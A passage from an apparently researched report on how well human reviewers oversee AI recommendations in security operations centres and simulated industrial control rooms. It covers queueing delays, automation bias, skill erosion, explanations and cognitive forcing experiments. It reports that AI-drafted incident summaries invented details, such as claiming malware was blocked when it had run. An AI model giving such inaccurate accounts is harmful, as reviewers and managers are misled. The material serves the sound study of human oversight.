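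Queues become long well before that limit because requests arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer to review than others. A reviewer who is idle at 10:00 cannot save that time for the six requests that arrive together at 10:20. Reviewers who are busy two-thirds of the time have enough slack to clear such a cluster before the next one, but if they are nearly always busy, new clusters arrive before they have finished the earlier ones.

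The table gives average waits for three reviewers, calculated with a standard queueing formula. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, review times vary widely around an average of 4 minutes, and reviewers take requests in the order they arrive.

| Requests per hour | Reviewers busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 1.8 min |
| 35 | 78% | 3.7 min |
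| 40 | 89% | 9.6 min |
| 44 | 98% | 57 min |
| 50 | Over capacity | Keeps growing |

Increasing requests by a third, from 30 to 40 an hour, makes the wait about five times as long. Waits during real attacks are probably longer than the table suggests, because one intrusion can trigger dozens of related alerts at once. The 4 minutes cover only the review. If the same three people also had to redo a tenth of the cases at 15 minutes each, the average would rise to 5.5 minutes, and 40 requests an hour would exceed their capacity.

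Staff can keep up by checking less. With 50 requests an hour, cutting the average review from 4 minutes to 3 reduces the workload to 83% of capacity, and the queue becomes manageable. This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard, and a manager who looks only at queue length would see an improvement.

A recovery involves fewer approvals, but often only one person can give them. If requests to the plant's process engineer arrive every 40 minutes on average and each takes half an hour, the engineer is busy 75% of the time. On the same assumptions as before, the average wait is 90 minutes. Adding security analysts would not shorten the wait, because they cannot judge how an action will affect the process.

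### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers miss errors even when they have enough time. One reason is the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of watching for something unusual. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies from the 1950s, writes that even a highly motivated person can pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. She adds that making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

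This applies most directly to systems that act first and report afterwards, where someone has to watch a stream of routine reports. It applies less to approvals in a busy SOC, where analysts constantly make decisions. In a recovery, approving a plan is short, intense work, and the risk comes later, over the days when staff watch restored systems for signs that the attacker has returned. Bainbridge concludes that automatic alarms have to do this kind of monitoring, although someone must then notice if the alarm itself fails.

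Even when they aren't tired, people expect to find what they usually find. In tasks such as screening baggage images, they miss a larger share of dangerous items when those items are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If three reviewers share 40 approvals an hour, each sees about 107 in an eight-hour shift. At an error rate of 1%, only about one of these is wrong. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and may never learn about the mistake.

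A recovery plan contains several actions, each of which can be wrong. If every action in a six-step plan has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 11% of plans contain at least one mistake, so reviewers should expect errors more often than the rate per action suggests. But they may see only a few plans a year, which gives them little opportunity to learn what the errors look like.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, or to use it in place of one's own search for information. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might approve a wipe although the ticket records that the forensic copy failed. It can also lead people to overlook something the system did not mention, so an operator might assume that only one server is infected because the plan lists only one. Complacency,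 a closely related problem, means monitoring automation less than one should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Most serious incidents fit this description, because the person approving the plan is also answering calls from managers and suppliers.

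A team that overlooks an infected server may get another chance if the server produces another alert, but following a bad recommendation can be impossible to undo. A team could reduce this risk by asking the operator to write down the next action before seeing the AI's proposal. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think about it before they accept advice. *Does More Advice Help* (2024) notes that such methods reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. They also take time. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefit for routine alerts, but a few unnecessary rejections of the AI's advice seem acceptable before an irreversible action.

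Another possibility is to return control to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-established way to prevent complacency and reproduces the effect in a computer simulation. In a SOC, analysts could receive some alerts without an AI verdict. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. That warning applies to planting deliberate errors among the AI's recommendations to keep reviewers alert. Planting errors would also be dangerous in a live recovery and is safer in exercises.

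### How automation erodes skill

Bainbridge's central argument is that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which includes taking over in an emergency. Emergencies demand more skill than normal operation, but the operators have had little practice because they have spent months watching the machine do the work. A skilled operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct the mistake.

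The same happens to knowledge. People retrieve facts more easily when they use them often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the early 1980s were relying on skills their operators had acquired under manual control, and that the next generation would lack those skills. She argues that following a computer's advice does not replace this experience, because people who follow instructions act more slowly and get no practice in working out what to do.

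Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation. Knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next is now called situation awareness. If a planner has directed the first three steps of a recovery and then fails, someone has to work out which machines are clean, which passwords still work and why the planner chose that order.

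Operator skill makes no difference in very fast failures, such as the water tank and reactor scenarios that Abbas and colleagues generated. Bainbridge argues that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if no such response is possible and failure would be unacceptable. She also recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. The skill problem is therefore most serious in recoveries that last hours or days, and in processes that operators have to keep stable because they cannot simply switch them off.

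How far the argument applies to a SOC depends on which tasks the AI takes. Bainbridge points out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. An analyst who still investigates dozens of alerts a day gets the same practice. However, junior analysts learn to read logs by working first-tier cases, and if AI closes most of those, future second-tier analysts may lack the experience to overrule it. This is a prediction from theory, and it may take years to show up in data because today's senior analysts trained before the AI arrived.

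The usual remedy is training. Bainbridge recommends using simulators to teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She says the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have the fewest chances to intervene. She also finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, to training, procedures and design. A longer playbook, for instance, could leave an operator less time to think because there is more to consult.

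Operators can keep some of their skill by occasionally writing plans without the planner and comparing them with the planner's. This takes time that the AI was supposed to save, so it belongs in the cost model too. If a team takes two hours to write a recovery plan by hand and does this once a month, it spends 24 hours a year, which seems a small amount of time for a plant that cannot safely shut down.

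### Whether explanations help

Most AI systems can give reasons for their recommendations. Fok and Weld argue that such an explanation improves an individual decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Verifiability is how easily someone can confirm a claim without redoing the work behind it.

In their main example, an AI claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the good answers and spend time only on the bad ones, so the two together can outperform either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. The check can confirm that a route exists, but a line that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none.

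Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Fok and Weld give two reasons why these explanations seldom help. The AI can be wrong for plausible reasons, and the explanation then makes a bad answer more convincing. It can also be right for bad reasons, and the person may then reject a correct answer or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch.

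Fok and Weld support the claim with a list of 29 combinations of study and task. In all 5 where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining 3 they did, but they did equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. Someone else might have judged differently, so the list illustrates the theory but is not a strong test of it.

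In incident response, a sentence such as "the login looks suspicious because of its timing and location" explains the AI's verdict but gives the analyst little to check. A link to the exact log entry is better, because the analyst can open it and confirm that the login took place, along with its time, account and address. However, the analyst can't tell from that entry whether the AI missed other suspicious logins.

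A variation on the maze, in which the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, is closer to recovery planning. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to one exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two. They expect that drawing the shortest route to all three would help, since the person could compare them. Hammar and colleagues' planner also compares three candidates at each step, but shows the reviewer only its choice. If Fok and Weld are right, showing the rejected candidates and their predicted recovery times could make the planner easier to check, although the reviewer would still have to judge whether those predictions were realistic.

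Some evidence suggests that explanations can be useful even when they don't let people verify the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, meaning that people who had been wrong accepted good advice more often. RSR changed from 72% to 69%, which was not a statistically significant difference, so there was no clear increase in accepting bad advice.

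The gain was small, however. With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, which was not significantly better than how they did alone. The researchers also selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86%. People who see that much bad advice may be more suspicious than an analyst whose AI is nearly always right.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased RAIR but reduced RSR, so people were more willing to accept both good and bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and the paper cautions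 that the explanations did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Does More Advice Help*, found no significant difference in decision performance between AI help with and without explanations. These findings broadly match what Fok and Weld would predict, but the tasks were very different from security work.

The effect may also depend on how much a person already trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) accepts that plausible explanations can cause over-reliance, but proposes showing them when trust is low, so that people do not dismiss good advice without considering it. On this view, the same explanation could help a plant engineer who has decided never to listen to a planner and mislead a tired analyst who already trusts the system.

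A stronger objection is that Fok and Weld consider one decision at a time. They acknowledge that explanations which faithfully describe an AI's reasoning may help people understand its abilities over time. In a recovery, each decision depends on earlier ones, and the operator may have to take over halfway through. A talk hosted by NASA argued for transparency because more automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails, and transparency can reduce those problems by supporting situation awareness. An explanation that doesn't improve the operator's decision to approve step two could still help if they have to carry out step five without the planner.

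Whether a reader can verify a claim also depends on their expertise. A log entry that settles a question for a security analyst may mean nothing to a process engineer, so a plan that involves both needs separate evidence for each. Some claims will remain uncertain for everyone, such as the claim that the attacker will not return, so the decision to reconnect a plant has to rest partly on judgement, whatever evidence the planner displays.

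## Experiments with security analysts

Few experiments with security staff have published figures on how often participants accept wrong AI output. Most report participants' speed, accuracy, preferred output or stated trust in the system. The tasks involved triage, investigation and report writing for ordinary computer networks, so the results apply only indirectly to recovery plans.

### Summarising real incidents

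In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied the last step of a response, in which an analyst writes up the case. They recruited 18 analysts from Google's own detection and response team, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience. They selected 50 closed cases from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, summarised each case from its ticket. Six of the seven researchers worked at Google.

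In the first part, 15 analysts read each ticket and chose between the AI's summary and the one a colleague had written at the time. The researchers labelled the summaries only A and B. The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). The figure was 79% for malware cases but about half for phishing and cryptocurrency mining. The table shows how often analysts gave each reason for their choice.

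| Reason | AI summary worse | Human summary worse |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details | 35% | 41% |
| Factual errors | 42% | 4% |
| Too long or too short | 17% | 11% |
| Hard to read | 2% | 14% |

People left out details about as often as the AI did, but the AI made about ten times as many factual errors. One AI summary implied that Google's defences had blocked some malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another claimed that a project's owner was working to improve security, which was not in the ticket. A manager or lawyer who read only the summary could not notice either mistake.

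Next, 15 analysts wrote summaries of cases they had not yet seen, 75 from an AI draft and 67 from a blank page. They reported correcting factual errors in 59% of the drafts, and they changed at least 27% of the text in half of them. They averaged 250 seconds with a draft and 310 seconds without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both times include reading the ticket, which may have taken longer than the writing. An analyst who had just handled the case would already know the facts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much time a draft saves in normal work.

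The analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 13 preferred to work from drafts and 5 preferred to write on their own. Those who disliked the drafts mostly objected to having to fact-check them. One said that when the AI invented details, correcting its draft took longer than writing a new summary. Another valued writing the summary as a chance to confirm that the investigation had followed every lead. An AI draft could remove that final check even if everything in the draft were true.

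Finally, two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier stages compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%, and rated the rest equal. This is the most favourable result for AI in the study, but the comparison was uneven. Analysts had written the originals during ordinary work, while the people editing the drafts had instructions on what a good summary contains and knew researchers would study the result. The summaries written from a blank page in the same experiment would have made a fairer comparison, but the two analysts did not rate them.

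Kramer and colleagues also did not count the errors that remained after editing, though they warn that tired analysts may let some through. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. That would reduce the work of correcting drafts, but people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

### Investigating alerts with a vendor's tool

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), published by the non-profit industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes a test of an AI investigation tool made by Dropzone AI. The study randomly assigned 148 people in SOC and incident response roles to Dropzone's tool or to standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft, according to Virtualization Review's trade-press article *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about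 failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords.

People with the AI tool finished 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the login alert. They were also more accurate, but published figures differ on the size of the gain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of people with the tool reached the right conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68% of the control group. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Virtualization Review puts the control group at 86% on the storage alert and 81% on the login alert, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points. The Alliance's figures are probably correct, since they match its headline claim of a 22 to 29% improvement.

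The Alliance also concludes that AI protects analysts from fatigue. It checked each investigation for seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29% in the control group but by only 16% among analysts with the AI tool. However, the second alert may have been harder to investigate thoroughly. Two alerts are also too few to represent a full shift.

The AI and control groups both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though the control group was wrong roughly a third of the time, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. Virtualization Review takes the ratings as a sign that the gains did not come from over-reliance. This does not follow, because people can accept everything a tool tells them without feeling more confident than usual.

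Dropzone AI had a commercial interest in the result. Dropzone AI (2025) called the study independent but also said it was released "in partnership with" the Alliance, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) attributed the report to both organisations in a press release. The Alliance does not name a funder on its page for the report. The vendor's involvement matters particularly here because the results depend on only two alerts, and Dropzone AI's product may handle some alerts much better than others.

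Microsoft had earlier run randomised trials of Security Copilot, its LLM assistant for security staff, and reported that people worked faster and more accurately with it. Those trials date from around the product's release in 2024 and used now-outdated models, so they are mainly of historical interest. Later evidence on Copilot comes from the records of organisations that chose to use it.

### Showing reasons and confidence

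An AI tool can present the same verdict in different ways, and Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four of them. Rajhans is a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. They saw four alerts with each display:

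- Confidence: bars and colours showed how likely the AI considered its verdict to be right.
- Rationale: two or three sentences gave the AI's observation, reasoning and conclusion.
- Counterfactual: a panel described what would have changed the verdict, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.
- Hybrid: participants saw the confidence bar and could open a rationale beneath it.

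| Display | Alerts classified correctly | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Participants correctly classified about 16 more of the 96 alerts with the hybrid display than with the confidence display, and took less than a second longer per alert. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the hybrid and counterfactual displays. A counterfactual gives an analyst something specific to check, such as whether the address is on the list, so it comes closer to Fok and Weld's idea of a verifiable explanation. But the hybrid did at least as well without a counterfactual, so verifiability can't be the only thing that helped.

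The study had no condition without an explanation, and Rajhans does not report separate results for alerts the AI got wrong. Rajhans concludes that novices sometimes accepted fluent rationales uncritically, but gives no acceptance rates to support this. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means that people trusted the AI more, whether or not that trust was justified.

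In a larger experiment, *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with security knowledge worked with an AI to block malicious internet domains. Explanations did not improve their joint performance or increase their reported workload, and people who saw explanations trusted the AI less. Participants' comments suggested that they judged domains by their own criteria, and that seeing how the AI separated malicious domains from benign ones made some cases more ambiguous. Lower trust would be useful if it helped people reject bad advice, but that should also have improved their performance.

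These results don't necessarily conflict, because Rajhans compared types of explanation with each other, while Roch and colleagues tested the effect of adding explanations. One type can be better than another even if neither improves on having no explanation. The hybrid display's 82% can't show that explanations help without a result for the AI's verdict alone to compare it with.

Explanations also take effort to read. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, cite Zhong and Yayla (2025) for the view that explanations in incident response give analysts more to interpret and change what they attend to. Zhong and Yayla describe their contribution as "challenges and propositions", so this is better treated as a hypothesis than as an experimental result. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, conclude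 that explanations redistribute mental load rather than remove it, partly because people shift their attention from the alert to the explanation.

Participants in Rajhans's study rated the workload of counterfactuals much higher than that of the confidence display, whereas Roch and colleagues found no increase in workload from explanations. The amount of detail may account for some of this difference. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), a study of AI explanations in SOCs, warns that they can overwhelm analysts with irrelevant detail or leave out information they need.

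A confidence score alone takes less effort to read, but it can mislead. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), people tend to assume a high-confidence verdict is correct even when the scores match the real risk poorly. They may then dismiss low-confidence alerts without considering that a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. The paper proposes a display that accounts for this difference and tests it in a simulation, so we don't yet know whether analysts would behave as the simulation assumes.

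### Early errors and assertive wording

Trust also depends on what an analyst has already seen the AI do. Malamas and Koutras gave participants a stream of simulated alerts and a triage tool whose recommendations were sometimes misleading. They recorded each decision, how long it took and whether it differed from the AI's recommendation. They also occasionally asked participants to explain their reasoning.

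Some participants gradually accepted more recommendations, spent less time on each, and described later decisions as obvious. Others, who saw misleading recommendations early in the session, kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. Both habits tended to persist, though a serious failure was more likely to change a participant's behaviour than a gradual improvement in accuracy.

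Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when the tool stated them as definite than when it hedged, even if they had been sceptical before. A run of confident recommendations made routine acceptance begin sooner. If this holds in practice, rewriting "may indicate" as "indicates" could change what analysts do even if the evidence stayed the same.

These findings are only suggestive. Malamas and Koutras give no sample size or effect sizes, and not all their participants were SOC analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same AI behaviour, yet they compare people who encountered an early error with people who did not. They may have compared people who noticed the error with people who missed it. Those who noticed it may have been more careful from the start, and would then have overridden the tool more often even without an early error.

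Randomly assigning some participants to see an early error would settle the question. The answer would matter to any SOC that tests a tool on live alerts before adopting it, because a few mistakes in the first week could lead analysts to reject good output for months, and an unusually good first week could make them careless.

### Why accuracy is not enough

To judge how much protection human approval provides, a SOC needs to know what share of the AI's wrong outputs its analysts accept. The table shows each study's closest measure of that share.

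| Study | Participants | Closest measure to wrong acceptance | Other main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 Google analysts | Factual errors that analysts reported correcting | Preference, time, effort |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people in SOC and response roles | Share of final conclusions that were right | Time, completeness, confidence |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts and 12 students | Share of alerts classified correctly | Time, workload, reported trust |
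| Roch and colleagues | 139 people with security knowledge | Joint performance in blocking domains | Reported trust, workload |
| Malamas and Koutras | Unstated number, not all SOC analysts | Overrides after misleading recommendations | Decision time, stated reasons |

Accuracy does not distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. In the Alliance's study, 15% of people with the AI tool reached the wrong conclusion about the login alert. Either problem could explain this, but they call for opposite changes to the tool. Malamas and Koutras come closest to separating the two, because they planted misleading recommendations and recorded how people responded, but without a sample size their results cannot provide a dependable rate.

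Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while the researchers varied its reasoning, source citations and confidence indicators. The experiment would address the main concern of the practitioners they interviewed, who ranked over-reliance above hallucination. Outside security, researchers have already measured acceptance of wrong AI output this way, including in tests of designs meant to reduce it.

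### Making people think before they accept

Doctors practise cognitive forcing when they make themselves pause before a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of this with AI suggestions on 199 people recruited online. In the first, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they asked for it.

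Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. When it did, people who were shown its suggestion and an explanation right away chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

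Across all questions, accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since people did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have benefited a little less from the AI when it was right. They also tended to like the AI system less in the conditions where they best resisted its errors. In a SOC, analysts who find a step annoying may learn to click through it.

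Buçinca and colleagues put no time pressure on their participants. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested one form of cognitive forcing with and without a countdown. In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to fictional aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a poorer or wrong one. Some participants saw its recommendation immediately, and others only after giving their own answer. The table shows how often these two groups accepted a poorer or wrong recommendation, and their average time per puzzle.

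| | Recommendation first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 41% accepted, 76 s | 36% accepted, 79 s |
| Time pressure | 59% accepted, 41 s | 44% accepted, 55 s |

Without a countdown, the two designs gave similar results. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the recommendation accepted bad advice 15 percentage points less often but took 14 seconds longer on each puzzle. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (76% compared with 74%), so the main benefit of answering first was in the kind of error people made, which matters most before an irreversible action.

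In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked on puzzles with a countdown that ran only part of the time. They kept answering quickly after the countdown was removed, which suggests that the effects of time pressure can last. A security team that spends the first hours of an attack making rapid containment decisions might likewise rush the recovery plan the next day, even with time to check it. This is a guess based on a puzzle experiment, but an incident response exercise could test it.

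Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis, making these people answer before seeing the recommendation improved their accuracy on hard puzzles. The others were usually just as accurate, and faster, when they saw the recommendation immediately. A SOC could apply cognitive forcing only to analysts who need it, but it would have to identify those who accept wrong output, which it can seldom do from ordinary tickets.

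Both experiments used members of the public, who had no knowledge of the subject and nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Researchers have tested cognitive forcing under time pressure, but apparently not with security staff handling an incident. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is closer to recovery planning because participants reviewed an AI's plan rather than a single answer. However, the plans were for writing tasks, where people can usually fix a bad step by rewriting the text.

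Even a short delay can greatly increase waiting times when approvals form a queue. In the earlier example of three reviewers handling 40 requests an hour, adding 14 seconds to each four-minute review would increase the average wait from 9.6 minutes to about 21. The same delay at each step of a six-step recovery plan would add less than a minute and a half in total, although writing down a recovery action probably takes longer than answering a puzzle.

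## Experiments in simulated control rooms

Security experiments leave out the decision plant engineers worry about most, which is how to keep a physical process safe while part of it is failing. Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere tested AI support for that decision on a simulated chemical plant. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 92 people dealt with equipment faults, a quarter of them with an AI system recommending what to do. The faults were ordinary breakdowns, not attacks. The AI advised on valves and pumps, whereas planners such as the one by Hammar and colleagues deal with computers.

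### The plant and its faults

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by partly oxidising methanol with air. A pump draws methanol from a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. If the pressure falls too far, air can enter and form a flammable mixture, or the tank can implode. The methanol then reacts with air in a hot reactor, which can overheat.

Participants sat in front of three screens. One gave an overview of the plant, another a diagram of whichever section they opened, and the third a list of alarms and whatever help their group received. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, they handled three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

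- Pressure control: the automatic control of the tank's pressure fails, so the participant has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- Nitrogen supply: the main source fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- Alarm flood: a temperature controller in the cooling system fails, and so does its manual control. The participant has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair, as alarms fill the screen.

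Everyone met the faults in this order, so the hardest one came last, when people were more practised but also more tired.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23 and changed one part of the set-up from each group to the next. The first, the baseline group, had paper procedures and a list of alarms all in white. The second group's list showed urgent alarms in red, medium ones in orange and minor ones in yellow. The third group had the coloured alarms and read the procedures on screen, and the fourth had the same set-up plus the AI. The effect of the AI is therefore the difference between the third and fourth groups' results.

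### How the recommendation system works

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain the system. (They are a different team from Abbas, Wang and Xu, who wrote *RISK*.) It contains no language model. Its main part is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links the plant's readings, possible faults and available actions over a series of time steps. Its designers built it from physical equations and expert knowledge. It estimates how likely each fault is and calculates the expected utility of each action:

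EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings)

U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if h is the true fault, P(h | readings) is the probability of that fault given the current readings, and the sum runs over all possible faults. The system recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose the tank's pressure is falling, and the readings indicate an 80% chance that the nitrogen supply has failed and a 20% chance that only the automatic control has failed. On an invented scale, switching to the backup is worth 100 if the supply has failed and 20 if only the control has. Adjusting the valve by hand is worth 10 and 100 in the same two cases. Switching has an expected utility of (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 20) = 84, and adjusting the valve has (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 100) = 28, so the system recommends switching.

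The screen then displays the relevant step of the written procedure. If the step needs a number, such as how far to open a valve, a reinforcement learning agent supplies it. The agent is a program that has learnt by trial and error to control that particular fault. The influence diagram gives a range for the same setting, and the screen displays the agent's value only if it falls within that range. Otherwise the participant sees only the range. This guards against strange output from the agent, whose workings are hard to inspect. The participant acknowledges the suggestion with a button and carries out the step by hand.

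The system selects steps from procedures that engineers have written, so it can't invent a step, as a language model can. However, somebody has to model every fault in advance, and Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that this is highly complex for a whole industrial process.

### Performance by group

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares the groups' performance using data from 87 of the participants. In both tank faults, people with the AI took their first action sooner, restored the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms than the on-screen group. In the nitrogen supply fault, they also set the pump closer to the value in the procedure. Most of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group also received better grades for "overall performance", but the researchers based the grade on recovery time in the tank faults, so it adds no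 new evidence for those faults.

Part of the gain may come from earlier warning rather than better advice. The system could announce a fault before any alarm sounded, while the other groups had to notice it themselves or wait for the alarm. A more sensitive alarm might have produced some of the same improvement, but no group received early warnings alone, so the size of that effect is unknown.

In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms than the on-screen group, but the two did not differ significantly on any other measure. A rough calculation suggests that, with 21 people left in each group, the test had a good chance of detecting a difference in failure rates only if it was at least about 40 percentage points. The researchers could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the AI.

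Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success using two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. For the pressure control fault, the estimates were at least 94% for every group. The table shows the estimates for the other two faults.

| Group | Nitrogen supply, network | Nitrogen supply, regression | Alarm flood, network | Alarm flood, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
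| White alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, the Bayesian network ranks the AI group third, while the regression ranks it first. The regression's ranking deserves less weight because the model has a single coefficient for the type of support and seems to treat the four groups as equal steps on a scale. Its estimates therefore tend to rise or fall steadily from the first group to the last, whereas the Bayesian network can estimate each group separately.

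In a direct comparison, the group with coloured alarms failed less often in the flood than the baseline group did, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Neither on-screen procedures nor the AI made a significant difference to failures. The result for coloured alarms could be a fluke, because it was one of 31 tests comparing those two groups. But participants also found the colours useful. In the flood, people with paper procedures rated the help they got in telling urgent alarms from minor ones 4.14 on average with colours and 2.19 without.

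Of the three faults, the alarm flood most resembles a serious attack, because many things go wrong at once and nobody in the control room can repair the cause. The evidence that the AI helps is also weakest for this fault. A plant with a limited budget might do better to fix its alarms before buying a planner.

### How participants used the advice

The performance figures don't show how often people in the AI group followed the AI's advice. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers saw many participants rely on the on-screen procedures instead. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Several did not notice a suggestion at first, and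 some skipped crucial steps while using the system.

The AI's steps were a shortened version of the same procedures, so at least some of these conflicts were probably not real, but an operator with a few minutes to save a reactor can't easily tell which ones are. A SOC that gives its analysts both a playbook and a recovery planner could have the same problem, especially if the two use different names for the same machine or action.

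Participants did not always follow human instructions either. During the alarm flood, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it alone.

Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator chooses to see them, so that people use their own judgement first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this as one form of cognitive forcing. However, hiding the suggestions would delay the early warning that may account for much of the AI group's speed. A compromise would be to announce the fault immediately and hide only the recommended action.

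### Workload and situation awareness

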